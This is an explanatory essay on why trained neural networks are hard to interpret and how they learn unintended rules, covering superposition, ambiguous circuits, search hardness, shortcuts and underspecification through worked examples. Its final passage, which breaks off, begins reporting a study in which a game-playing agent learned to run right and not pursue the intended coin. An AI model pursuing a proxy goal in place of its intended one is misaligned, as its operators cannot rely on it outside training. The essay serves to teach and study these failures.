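# Why the patterns that machine-learning models learn are hard to interpret, and how they produce unwanted results

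## What a trained network contains, and what it would mean to read it

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To filter junk mail, a programmer can write out the tests that the filter should apply, or can collect many messages that people have already sorted and let an automatic procedure search for a calculation that reproduces the sorting. Most systems made from examples today, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The automatic procedure sets the numbers in the chain, and no person writes down the rule that those numbers implement.

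Interpretability research tries to recover the rule a trained network has learned. The need is partly practical, because a network can match every example in its training data by following a rule its makers never wanted, and then make mistakes on cases the examples left out.

### From input to output

A network takes in numbers and outputs numbers. A photograph enters as brightness values, and a text as lists of numbers that represent words and pieces of words. The layers between input and output consist of small units called neurons. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function, which acts as a threshold. A common activation function replaces negative sums with zero and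 leaves other sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer. After training, the weights (including the constants) stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Here is an invented network small enough to work by hand. Its inputs, a and b, are the positions of two switches on a staircase, 0 for down and 1 for up. The output should be 1 when the lamp is to be lit. In between sit two hidden neurons, p and q:

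p = max(0, 1×a + 1×b + 0)

q = max(0, 1×a + 1×b − 1)

output = 1×p − 2×q + 0

With both switches up, p is 2 and q is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0 and the lamp stays dark. The four possible cases come out as follows.

| a | b | p | q | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The whole network consists of nine numbers: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0. The sentence "lit when exactly one switch is up" is not among them. A reader gets it by running the cases and looking for words that cover them all. With a little more work, the reader can describe what each neuron does: p counts the switches that are up, q comes on only when both are up, and the output is p minus twice q.

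The sentence is still a guess about anything beyond the four cases. A second network, with p = max(0, a − b), q = max(0, b − a) and output = p + q, gives the same four answers, so someone with only the table could not tell which network was running the lamp. But if dimmers replace the switches and both are set to 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

### How training finds the numbers

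Training needs examples with their right answers and a loss function, which is a formula that scores how far the network's output is from the right answer. Suppose the staircase network is finished except that the weight from q to the output is −1 instead of −2. With both switches up, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but the right answer is 0. Squared error, a common loss, is then (1 − 0)² = 1. By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × (output − target) × q = 2 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 2. A positive slope means that raising the weight would increase the loss, so the training procedure, gradient descent, lowers the weight by the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.2, the output to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. Ten such steps bring the weight to about −1.89 and the loss to about 0.01. The other three cases do not affect this weight, because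 q is 0 in all of them.

In a real training run, the weights start at random values and are all adjusted together. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers then usually test the network on examples they held back and, if it does well, put it to use. Nobody has to state a rule at any point. The procedure in the switch example used only four answers and a score, without the rule "exactly one switch".

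The developers of large models are in the same position. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company's engineers design the rules of training and leave the specific behaviours to emerge. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares networks to things that people grow rather than build. It concludes that researchers therefore study a network as a biologist would, by observation, conjecture and refutation, even though it is a formal system with every part exactly specified.

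Watching a network train is not enough to understand it either. Stein and Raidl call our failure to understand how the weights change during training "learning opacity", and point out that even designers with complete access to the process face it. They attribute it to three properties of training: the outcome can depend heavily on the random starting weights, it can depend heavily on the particular training data, and each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced. They suspect that some of this opacity cannot be eliminated, because removing those properties would change how networks learn.

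### Three meanings of "we do not understand the model"

One meaning of "black box" is that nobody can see inside. This is true for outsiders when a company keeps a model on its own servers, but false for an open model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported at the end of October that the French AI company had put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Anyone with enough disk space can look up any of the trillion weights, and can see any activation by running the model. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, rejects the term "black box" in favor of "glass box", because the weights and the geometry are visible but their meaning is unknown.

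Someone who can look up a network's weights may still be unable to follow its computation. At one weight per second, reading a trillion weights would take about 31,700 years. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) uses the term "Humphreys opacity" for cases where the person responsible for a process cannot survey its steps from input to output in time to act on them. A network can be opaque in this way even if it is entirely public. The larger problem is that a list of every step, which a computer could produce in moments, would explain nothing.

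A person may also mean that nobody can say what the parts stand for. *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* (2025) calls this "semantic opacity", the difficulty of putting a model's learned representations into terms that people understand. In the staircase network, this meant working out that "q = 1" stood for "both switches are up", which took a few seconds of thought.

The complaint may instead be that nobody can predict what the model will do on inputs unlike those it has already processed. This problem is separate from the question of meaning. An engineer who has used a model for a year may predict its behaviour fairly well without knowing what any neuron does. Conversely, someone could label p and q correctly for switches and never think to ask about dimmers. Publishing the weights solves neither problem, and interpretability research is mostly about these two.

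### What researchers look for inside

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that different papers use "feature", "circuit" and "mechanism" to refer to different quantities, which makes results hard to compare.

A feature, in the sense used here, is a property of the input that the network represents internally; in a mail filter, "this message asks for money" might be one. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. More often researchers look for a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions outright. How far the activations point along the direction says how strongly the feature is present. The staircase network already contains an example. Neither neuron matches "exactly one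 switch is up", since p is also active when both are up and q is active only then, but the pattern "one part p, minus two parts q" picks it out exactly. (Large networks may store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, a hypothesis that goes by the name of superposition.)

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to an activation to see how it affects the output. Holding q at 0 while both switches are up changes the output from 0 to 2. Holding it at 0 with one switch up changes nothing, because q was already 0. So the network needs q only when both switches are up.

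A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, the connections from both switches through q form a small circuit that detects when both are up. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that a circuit should be minimal, containing only what the task requires. The idea that networks contain circuits goes back at least to *Zoom In* (2020), which argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms.

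OpenAI researchers found an example in a small but real language model. In the programming language Python, a piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers trained models in which they forced most weights to be zero, then cut one of them down to the smallest part that could still choose the closing mark. Two neurons near the input turn the opening mark into two signals, one for whether a quote is present and one for whether it is single or double. Further on, an attention step (a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text) copies the type of mark to the end of the string. This circuit still works when everything else is removed, and the model fails at the task without the circuit's few connections. This is about as well as anyone has read a network, though the models were far smaller than the leading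 ones and large parts of them remain unexplained. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also finds the strongest evidence in narrow behaviours, such as continuing a repeated pattern or working out which person in a sentence receives something.

Even so, there may not be a single circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the staircase rule, which logicians call exclusive or. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that got every case right. For each of these, they listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation ("and", "or" and so on) consistent with its activations, and found 535.8 on average. That makes about 45,500 explanations of how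 the network computes one simple rule, most of them incompatible with one another.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical rules at once lowered the number, up to about four rules. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are far from a language model, and the ambiguity could shrink in networks that have to perform more tasks. They reply that someone would have to show why it should, which seems fair. If the purpose is to predict or steer the network, an explanation that makes this possible may be good enough, even if it isn't the only one.

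### Rules that fit the examples and fail later

Training can also produce the wrong rule. Suppose an office trains its mail filter on a year of its own messages, and nearly all the junk that year arrived at night. The link between the hour and junk is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not in general. A filter that marks messages as junk because of the hour has learned a shortcut, which is a rule that relies on a spurious correlation. Training is guided only by the loss, and this filter's loss may be as low as that of a filter that uses the content of the messages.

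The held-back test messages come from the same year, so the shortcut passes the test. Then the firm opens a branch in Singapore, and colleagues there start to write during the head office's night. The filter still applies the same rule, so it begins to throw away real mail. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives later.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

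Two questions remain. Why are the rules that networks learn so hard to decode, and why do some of them do well in testing but later produce outputs that nobody wanted? The mail filter shows how these questions are connected. An engineer who could read the filter would find the night-time rule before people in Singapore did.

Researchers have gone at them in quite different ways, and the results do not all carry the same kind of weight.

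| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | What must be true of every network that meets certain assumptions | Whether real networks meet them |
| Training experiment | That a change in the data or the procedure changes the learned rule | Whether larger models behave alike |
| Inspection of neurons | Which inputs go with a high activation | Whether the output depends on it |
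| Learned decomposition, in which a second network splits activations into simpler parts | That a few parts at a time can approximately rebuild the activations | Whether the model uses those parts, and whether others would do as well |
| Intervention | That changing an activation changes the output on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and other routes to the same output |
| Blind test with a planted fault | How often people or tools find a fault whose nature the organisers know | Whether faults that nobody planted are as easy to find |
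| Case report | That a failure happened in use | How common it is and, often, what caused it inside |

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a network's insides using the ladder from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Claims on the lowest rung are about associations, such as whether an activation goes up when the output does. Claims on the middle rung are about interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes the output. Claims on the top rung are counterfactuals, about what one particular input would have produced under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Inspection and learned decompositions, taken alone, show only associations, yet researchers often report the results as causal.

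Even the most basic finding, that a property can be predicted from a network's activations, may not show that the network learned anything about that property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions on display. They had run many comparisons without correcting for the number. The paper gives a similar example with BERT, a language model, using random weights and no training. A small classifier, given only this model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews, could tell favourable from unfavourable ones with some success. The model had learned nothing about reviews, but its activations still carried enough information about the wording for the classifier to use. A simple check for such false findings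 is to run the same method on a copy of the network with random weights and count only what the trained network adds. Interventions can also mislead, because several routes through a network may each be enough to produce the same output, so that blocking one of them changes nothing.

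## Mathematical arguments that learned patterns are hard to read

Part of the difficulty of interpreting a network can be shown mathematically, without examining any particular model. A network can store several features in the same neurons, so that no neuron has a meaning of its own. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Finding the smallest circuit that produces a behaviour can take impractically long. All three arguments rest on assumptions, some of them strong.

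### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons in which to record three features, A, B and C. Each feature gets a direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the amounts the feature adds to the activations of the first and second neurons. (These neurons have no activation function, so their activations can be negative.) When several features are on, their arrows add up. To detect whether a feature is on, the next layer multiplies each activation by that feature's number for the same neuron and adds the products to get a reading. With only A on, the activations are (1, 0), and the reading for A is 1×1 + 0×0 = 1, which is correct. The readings for B and C should be 0, but the reading for B is −0.5×1 + 0.87×0 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5.

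A cut-off at zero removes this error. The activation function from the staircase example, known as ReLU, does exactly that.

| Features on | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When A and B are on together, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. When all three are on, the arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as if none were on.

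The damage this does depends on how often features are on together. If each of three features is on in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on together in 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, of inputs. If each is on in half of inputs, still independently, two or more are on together in half of all inputs.

The obvious alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and leave C out, filling in C's average value every time. If each feature is on in a share p of inputs, and the error is the sum of the squared misses on each feature, leaving C out gives an average error of p(1 − p) per input. The triangle's error is zero when one feature is on, 0.5 when two are on and 3 when all three are on, which averages to 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. At p = 5%, the average error is 0.004 for the triangle and 0.048 for leaving C out. At p = 50%, it is 0.56 for the triangle and 0.25 for leaving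 C out. The two errors are equal when p is one third. Training reduces the error, so one would expect it to pack rare features together and give common ones a neuron each.

Without the cut-off, the triangle's error at 5% would be 0.079, worse than leaving C out, because every feature that comes on alone produces two false readings of −0.5.

The triangle is confusing to someone who inspects the neurons one at a time. The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second has an activation of 0.87 when B is on and −0.87 when C is on. Both are polysemantic, like the neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, even though the three features are very simple. The model represents each feature as a direction, and neither neuron lines up with B's direction or C's.

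Even someone who knows the directions can read the features from the activations only if the code is sparse, meaning that few features are on at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red, with a third of full red and nothing else, produces the same two activations as a salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue, so nobody can tell from the activations which mixture was present. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, though, each pair of activations matches only one mixture.

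### What training does with more features than it has room for

The triangle is a hand-made arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether gradient descent produces such arrangements without help. They worked mostly at the AI company Anthropic, and their model has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is a list of n feature values and h is a shorter list of m activations. W holds one direction for each feature, and multiplying h by Wᵀ uses the same directions to read the feature values back. The constants in b, one per feature, shift these readings before the cut-off. A slightly negative b turns small false readings into zeros.

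The researchers invented the features, so unlike with a language model, they knew the right answer in advance. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by an importance the researchers chose.

In the first experiment, a model compressed 20 features into 5 activations, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, the model always stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always on. As the features became rarer, the model with the ReLU stored more of them by letting their directions overlap, starting with the less important features. The overlapping features first formed pairs with exactly opposite directions, and later formed other shapes.

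To see when the switch happens, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and a single activation. There are three sensible arrangements: store only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, with positive activations standing for one and negative activations for the other. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, and how often features were on from always to 1% of the time, training ten models at each setting.

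The resulting map, called a phase diagram, has three regions with sharp borders. The borders are easy to work out if each feature is either on, with probability p, or off. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. The opposite pair fails only when both features are on, because they cancel, so its average error is (1 + I)p². Dropping the second feature gives an average error of I × p(1 − p), and dropping the first gives p(1 − p). With equal importance, the opposite pair has the smallest average error whenever p is below one third. If one feature matters ten times as much as the other, p has to be below one twelfth. The features in the experiment took in-between values, which moves the borders, but the trained models and the researchers' calculation both showed the same abrupt change.

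The change is abrupt because the best solution switches from one arrangement to another where their loss curves cross, even though each curve is smooth. A small change in how common a feature is in the training data can therefore move that feature from its own dimension into a shared one, or out of the network altogether.

Elhage and colleagues drew a similar map for three features in two activations, but they compared only arrangements that drop a feature or that put two features in an opposite pair and give the third its own dimension. They left out the 120-degree triangle. For on-or-off features of equal importance, the pair arrangement has a loss of 2p², or 0.005 at p = 5%, so the triangle is slightly better at 0.004. Elsewhere in the paper, they agree that an equilateral triangle is best for three equally important and equally rare features.

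Triangles did appear in a larger experiment with 400 features in 30 dimensions, where each dimension is one number in the list h. To calculate how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, the researchers divided the squared length of its arrow by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every arrow, including its own. For a triangle, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The values clustered around a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape: 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons.

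Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is peculiar to the toy model. Their experiments also show that the shapes deform easily. When they made one of five features in a pentagon rarer, the others moved closer to it, until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the fifth feature vanished. A feature's direction therefore depends on the other features in the training data as well as on the feature itself, which makes it harder to build one dictionary of directions that works on every model.

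### How many features fit

Two dimensions are a tight squeeze, and the triangle's overlaps of 0.5 are large. In more dimensions the overlaps can be much smaller. A standard bound, which Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, says that when n directions share d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

or more. For n = 3 and d = 2, this gives the triangle's 0.5. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it gives 0.03. Only a perfectly even arrangement reaches the bound, and such arrangements do not exist for every n and d, but the trend explains why superposition could pay off in large networks.

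Small errors still add up when many features are on. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many features can be on at once in a layer like the one in *Toy Models*, if each feature is either on or off and the layer only has to identify which ones are on. If features come on at random and independently, and their directions are spread evenly with little overlap, this number can grow almost in proportion to the number of dimensions (as d / log n, for d dimensions and n features), and the layer will very probably get all of them right. If the layer has to be right for every possible combination, the number grows only as √d.

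Consider an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions. By the formula for perfectly even arrangements, the layer correctly reports any combination of up to three features but fails on some combinations of four. It still correctly reports at least one combination of six, because it fails only when the errors in a combination all push the same way.

*Toy Models of Superposition* concludes that the number of features is also limited, and for a given sparsity can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The argument uses compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a few measurements. Compressed sensing algorithms are more powerful than a single layer with a cut-off, so if a set of activations has too few dimensions for them to recover the features, the layer cannot recover them either.

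These results assume that a network represents features as directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues try to explain why it would in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), having first set out the mathematics in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). Their argument starts from hidden variables behind the data, such as whether a picture contains an elephant. They use a theorem from Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to sort inputs into categories. If the data come from a certain kind of random process, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the network's activations are a linear function of the hidden variables. Each variable then has a direction, and the activations for a combination are the sum of the activations for its parts.

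Klindt and colleagues tested this on an image model. They added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activations for a picture of both. The effect was statistically clear with ten such examples, and it was absent when they added the raw pixels instead of the activations.

By a result from compressed sensing, if at most K of N features are on at once, M activations are enough to recover them when M is larger than a constant times K log(N/K). With a million features and 100 on at once, K log(N/K) is about 920, so a layer with several thousand neurons could in principle carry a million features, depending on the constant. Since nobody has a list of the true features to compare with, the last step is to test people on the recovered features, for instance by asking them to pick the odd word out of a group.

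The steps of the argument make assumptions that do not quite match. The theorem about linear activations assumes as many dimensions as variables, but the compressed-sensing step is meant for cases with fewer dimensions than variables, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. The recovery guarantee also assumes that the directions are known, whereas a researcher studying a real model has to learn them from the activations.

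They also take the theorem as a sign that networks may learn the variables behind the data instead of memorising shortcuts. That seems too hopeful. In the mail filter from the previous section, the hour a message arrived is a real variable. A network could represent it perfectly, along with the request for money and every other variable, and still rely on the hour to decide what is junk.

### Several explanations for one network

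Superposition makes a network hard to read because directions overlap. Even without any overlap, the choice of directions can be arbitrary. Suppose a mail filter has one activation, h₁, for "asks for money" and another, h₂, for "unknown sender", and the next layer computes a junk score of 3h₁ + 1h₂. Now rotate the activations by about 53 degrees:

new first activation = 0.6h₁ − 0.8h₂

new second activation = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

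and rotate the next layer's weights in the same way, from (3, 1) to (1, 3). A message with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 scored 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 before. Its new activations are 0.4 and 2.2, and the new score is 1×0.4 + 3×2.2 = 7.

The two versions of the filter give every message the same score, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart, even though one has an activation that means "asks for money" and the other has two activations that mix money with the sender. In general, if W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers and R is a rotation, then (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) = W₂W₁, because the rotation and its reverse cancel. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words. Mixing the numbers in any reversible way works equally well if the next layer undoes it, so there is no reason to expect a single number to mean anything.

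A nonlinearity at each neuron removes this freedom. Suppose a message has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, and the activations pass through a ReLU before the next layer. In the original filter, both activations are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the score is 5. In the rotated filter, the activations are −1 and 2, the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the score becomes 3×2 = 6. The rotation no longer cancels because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on where the axes point. Some changes are still harmless, such as reordering the neurons, or doubling the weights into one and halving the weights out of it, but these leave each neuron responding to the same inputs as before. Elhage and colleagues call axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

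Even with the axes fixed, a network can have more than one explanation. Besides the arithmetical reading in the previous section, the small staircase network has a logical one, in which p means "at least one switch is up", q means "both switches are up", and the output means "p and not q". Both readings fit all four cases, but only the arithmetical one gives an answer for two dimmers set at half.

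Méloux and colleagues found thousands of competing explanations for a small network with a nonlinearity at every neuron. They also found ambiguity when they worked in the opposite order, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it inside the network. To test for a match, they copied an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Several algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and a single algorithm matched in several places.

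Méloux and colleagues discuss one possible response, which is to require more of an explanation, for example that it pass several complementary tests at once. Stricter tests would reduce the number of candidate explanations, but it is unknown whether they would leave only one. I​t is hard to be confident that they would, given how many candidates there were for such a small network.

### The cost of searching

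Even if any small circuit that works is acceptable, it still has to be found. A network with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. The six hidden neurons in the network of Méloux and colleagues have 64 subsets, and a computer can try them all. A network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that tests a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

A search can be fast even when there are many candidates. Twenty playing cards have more than two quintillion possible orders, but anyone can sort them in a few minutes by using a method that avoids trying each order. To show that circuit search is hard, a proof has to rule out such methods. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) try to do this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* for multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks of the kind described in the previous section.

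Researchers have turned the questions that interpretability researchers ask into exact computational problems. One is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a particular input, and another is to find a circuit that does so on all inputs. Others are to find which parts to remove or replace to change the output. Many of these problems are NP-hard or worse. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those despite decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

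Adolfi and colleagues prove that the usual ways around a hardness result also fail for many of these problems. Many stay hard even when some property of the network or the circuit, such as the number of layers, is small. Many also stay hard when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest, or when the method only has to succeed with a certain probability.

More modest questions can be answered quickly. A quasi-minimal circuit is one that works and contains at least one part it cannot work without. The search for one starts by putting the network's parts in any order and imagining them removed one by one. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single part must break it. Testing the halfway point shows which half to search next, and repeating this takes about 20 tests for a million parts. The circuit left just before the break may still contain many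 unnecessary parts, since only one of its parts is known to matter.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds on this kind of positive result with automated search methods and proofs that the circuits they return are quasi-minimal or locally minimal. Removing any single part of a locally minimal circuit breaks it. Local minimality is much more useful than quasi-minimality, although a far smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network.

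Decoding superposition is hard for the same reason. Klindt and colleagues note that finding the smallest set of features that accounts for a list of activations is NP-hard, even when all the directions are known. Researchers therefore use faster approximations such as sparse autoencoders, which do not always find the right set.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. The proofs construct networks whose weights encode another hard problem, and ordinary training does not aim to produce such networks. Planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found the exact optimum for lists of tens of thousands. Finding the smallest circuit in a trained network could be similarly feasible. Adolfi and colleagues grant this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their theorems rule out a search method that is fast and correct on every network,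 so anyone who claims to have found the smallest circuit in a large model needs to explain why that model is an easy case.

### From idealised networks to trained ones

Theorems about superposition hold for networks that meet their assumptions, and a real model may meet them only approximately. The least realistic assumption is probably that features occur independently. For example, elephants' trunks and ears tend to appear in the same photographs. If two features are each on in 5% of inputs and always occur together, they coincide in 5% of inputs, instead of the 0.25% expected if they were independent. A layer that stored them in opposite directions would lose both every time they occurred. Correlation also moves a network away from the average case that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse and towards their worst case, in which far fewer features can be on at once.

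Networks also represent some things that don't fit on a single direction. One exception that Klindt and colleagues mention is an object's pose, which returns to its starting point after a full turn. Plain addition also doesn't preserve which property belongs to which object, because "blue" plus "triangle" plus "red" plus "square" gives the same sum whether the triangle or the square is blue. A network that gets such scenes right must be doing something that the simple theory doesn't cover.

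There is some evidence that real models resemble the idealised ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite observations that weights in GPT-2, an early language model, share traits with the evenly spread arrangements in their theorems. They also cite work on word embeddings in which the vector for "tie" is close to a sum of directions, some related to clothing and others to competition results. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their own findings extend beyond toy models.

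A polysemantic neuron is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem, because polysemanticity can have other causes. In the rotated mail filter, both activations respond to both features, even though there are only two features and each could have its own activation. A nonlinearity makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Klindt and colleagues point out that directions can also overlap when there are enough dimensions to keep them apart. Establishing superposition in the sense of more features than neurons would require counting the features, and nobody knows how many a real network has.

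A neuron may also seem to represent several concepts only because of the categories the observer uses. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe a neuron in a human brain as representing several concepts because it responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to pictures of Lisa Kudrow. But the two women starred together in the sitcom *Friends*, and a researcher who had thought of "the cast of *Friends*" as a category could have said that the neuron had a single meaning.

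## Training experiments: how models learn rules that assume too much

The training examples and the training procedure both affect which of several cues a network relies on, and researchers can change either and see what happens. They often plant a misleading cue so that they know in advance which wrong rule to test for.

### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 pictures of cows and camels, and 950 of them show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The network could learn to answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, which would be right for 95% of the pictures. It could instead learn to go by the animal's shape, but that might be right for only 92%, because some of the animals are far away or half hidden.

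The loss is an average over all the pictures, and it doesn't measure why an answer was right. The background rule makes 50 mistakes and the shape rule makes 80, so training favours the background rule. No term in the loss reflects the fact that a cow on a beach is still a cow.

Then the network gets new pictures in which only 5% of the backgrounds match.

| Rule | Training pictures, 95% of backgrounds match | New pictures, 5% of backgrounds match |
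|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% right | 5% right |
| Shape | 92% right | 92% right |

Learning both rules would help less than one might expect. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.08 = 7.6% of the training pictures, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.92 = 4.6%. The best policy for a disagreement is therefore to go with the background. But that gives the background's answer every time, so the combined rule also falls to 5%. (A real network could also take into account how clear the outline is in each picture, which would rescue some cases.)

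With a million pictures in the same proportions, the background rule would still be more accurate than the shape rule, making 50,000 mistakes compared with 80,000. Adding just 33 pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass to the original thousand would put the shape rule ahead, because the background rule would then be right for 950 of 1,033 pictures, or just under 92%.

### When several rules fit equally well

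In the cow example, the misleading cue gives the best score on the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish this kind of failure from one in which the data don't determine which rule a model should learn. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. One of those models may follow the intended rule, but the pipeline has no means of selecting it over the others.

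Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days the infection lasts. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two look the same in early case counts. But by the standard formula for this model, 30% of the population is ill at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second. A program that fits β and D to the early counts will return different values depending on where its search starts.

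D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image model, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

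The seed can also affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. The researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. They then tested the versions on sentences in which the grammar determines the answer but a stereotype about who does which job could also influence it. For each version, they measured how closely its answers followed the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to the version's accuracy, so a developer who chose the most accurate version would have got a more or less random degree of stereotyping.

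Chance is not the only thing that decides between equally good rules. Training also tends to settle on whichever is easier to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A very small model shows one way this can happen. Suppose that now every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so that both cues are perfect. The background fills most of the picture, so let its signal be 3 for grass and −3 for sand, and let the shape's signal be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The model computes

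output = w₁ × background + w₂ × shape

and the target is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Both weights start at 0. The slope of the loss for each weight is proportional to the signal that the weight multiplies, so w₁ always moves three times as far as w₂. Training ends when the output for a cow, 3w₁ + w₂, reaches 1, which happens at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The weights 0 and 1, which ignore the background entirely, would fit the pictures just as well, but gradient descent from this starting point never gets there. For a cow on sand, the trained model's output is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so it answers "camel".

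Once the loss is zero, the slopes are also zero, so training stops moving the weights towards using the shape. In large networks, it is much harder to predict which rule will be the easy one to learn.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always put the coin at the far right during training, next to a wall, so an agent that learned to go right earned the same reward as one that learned to get the coin.

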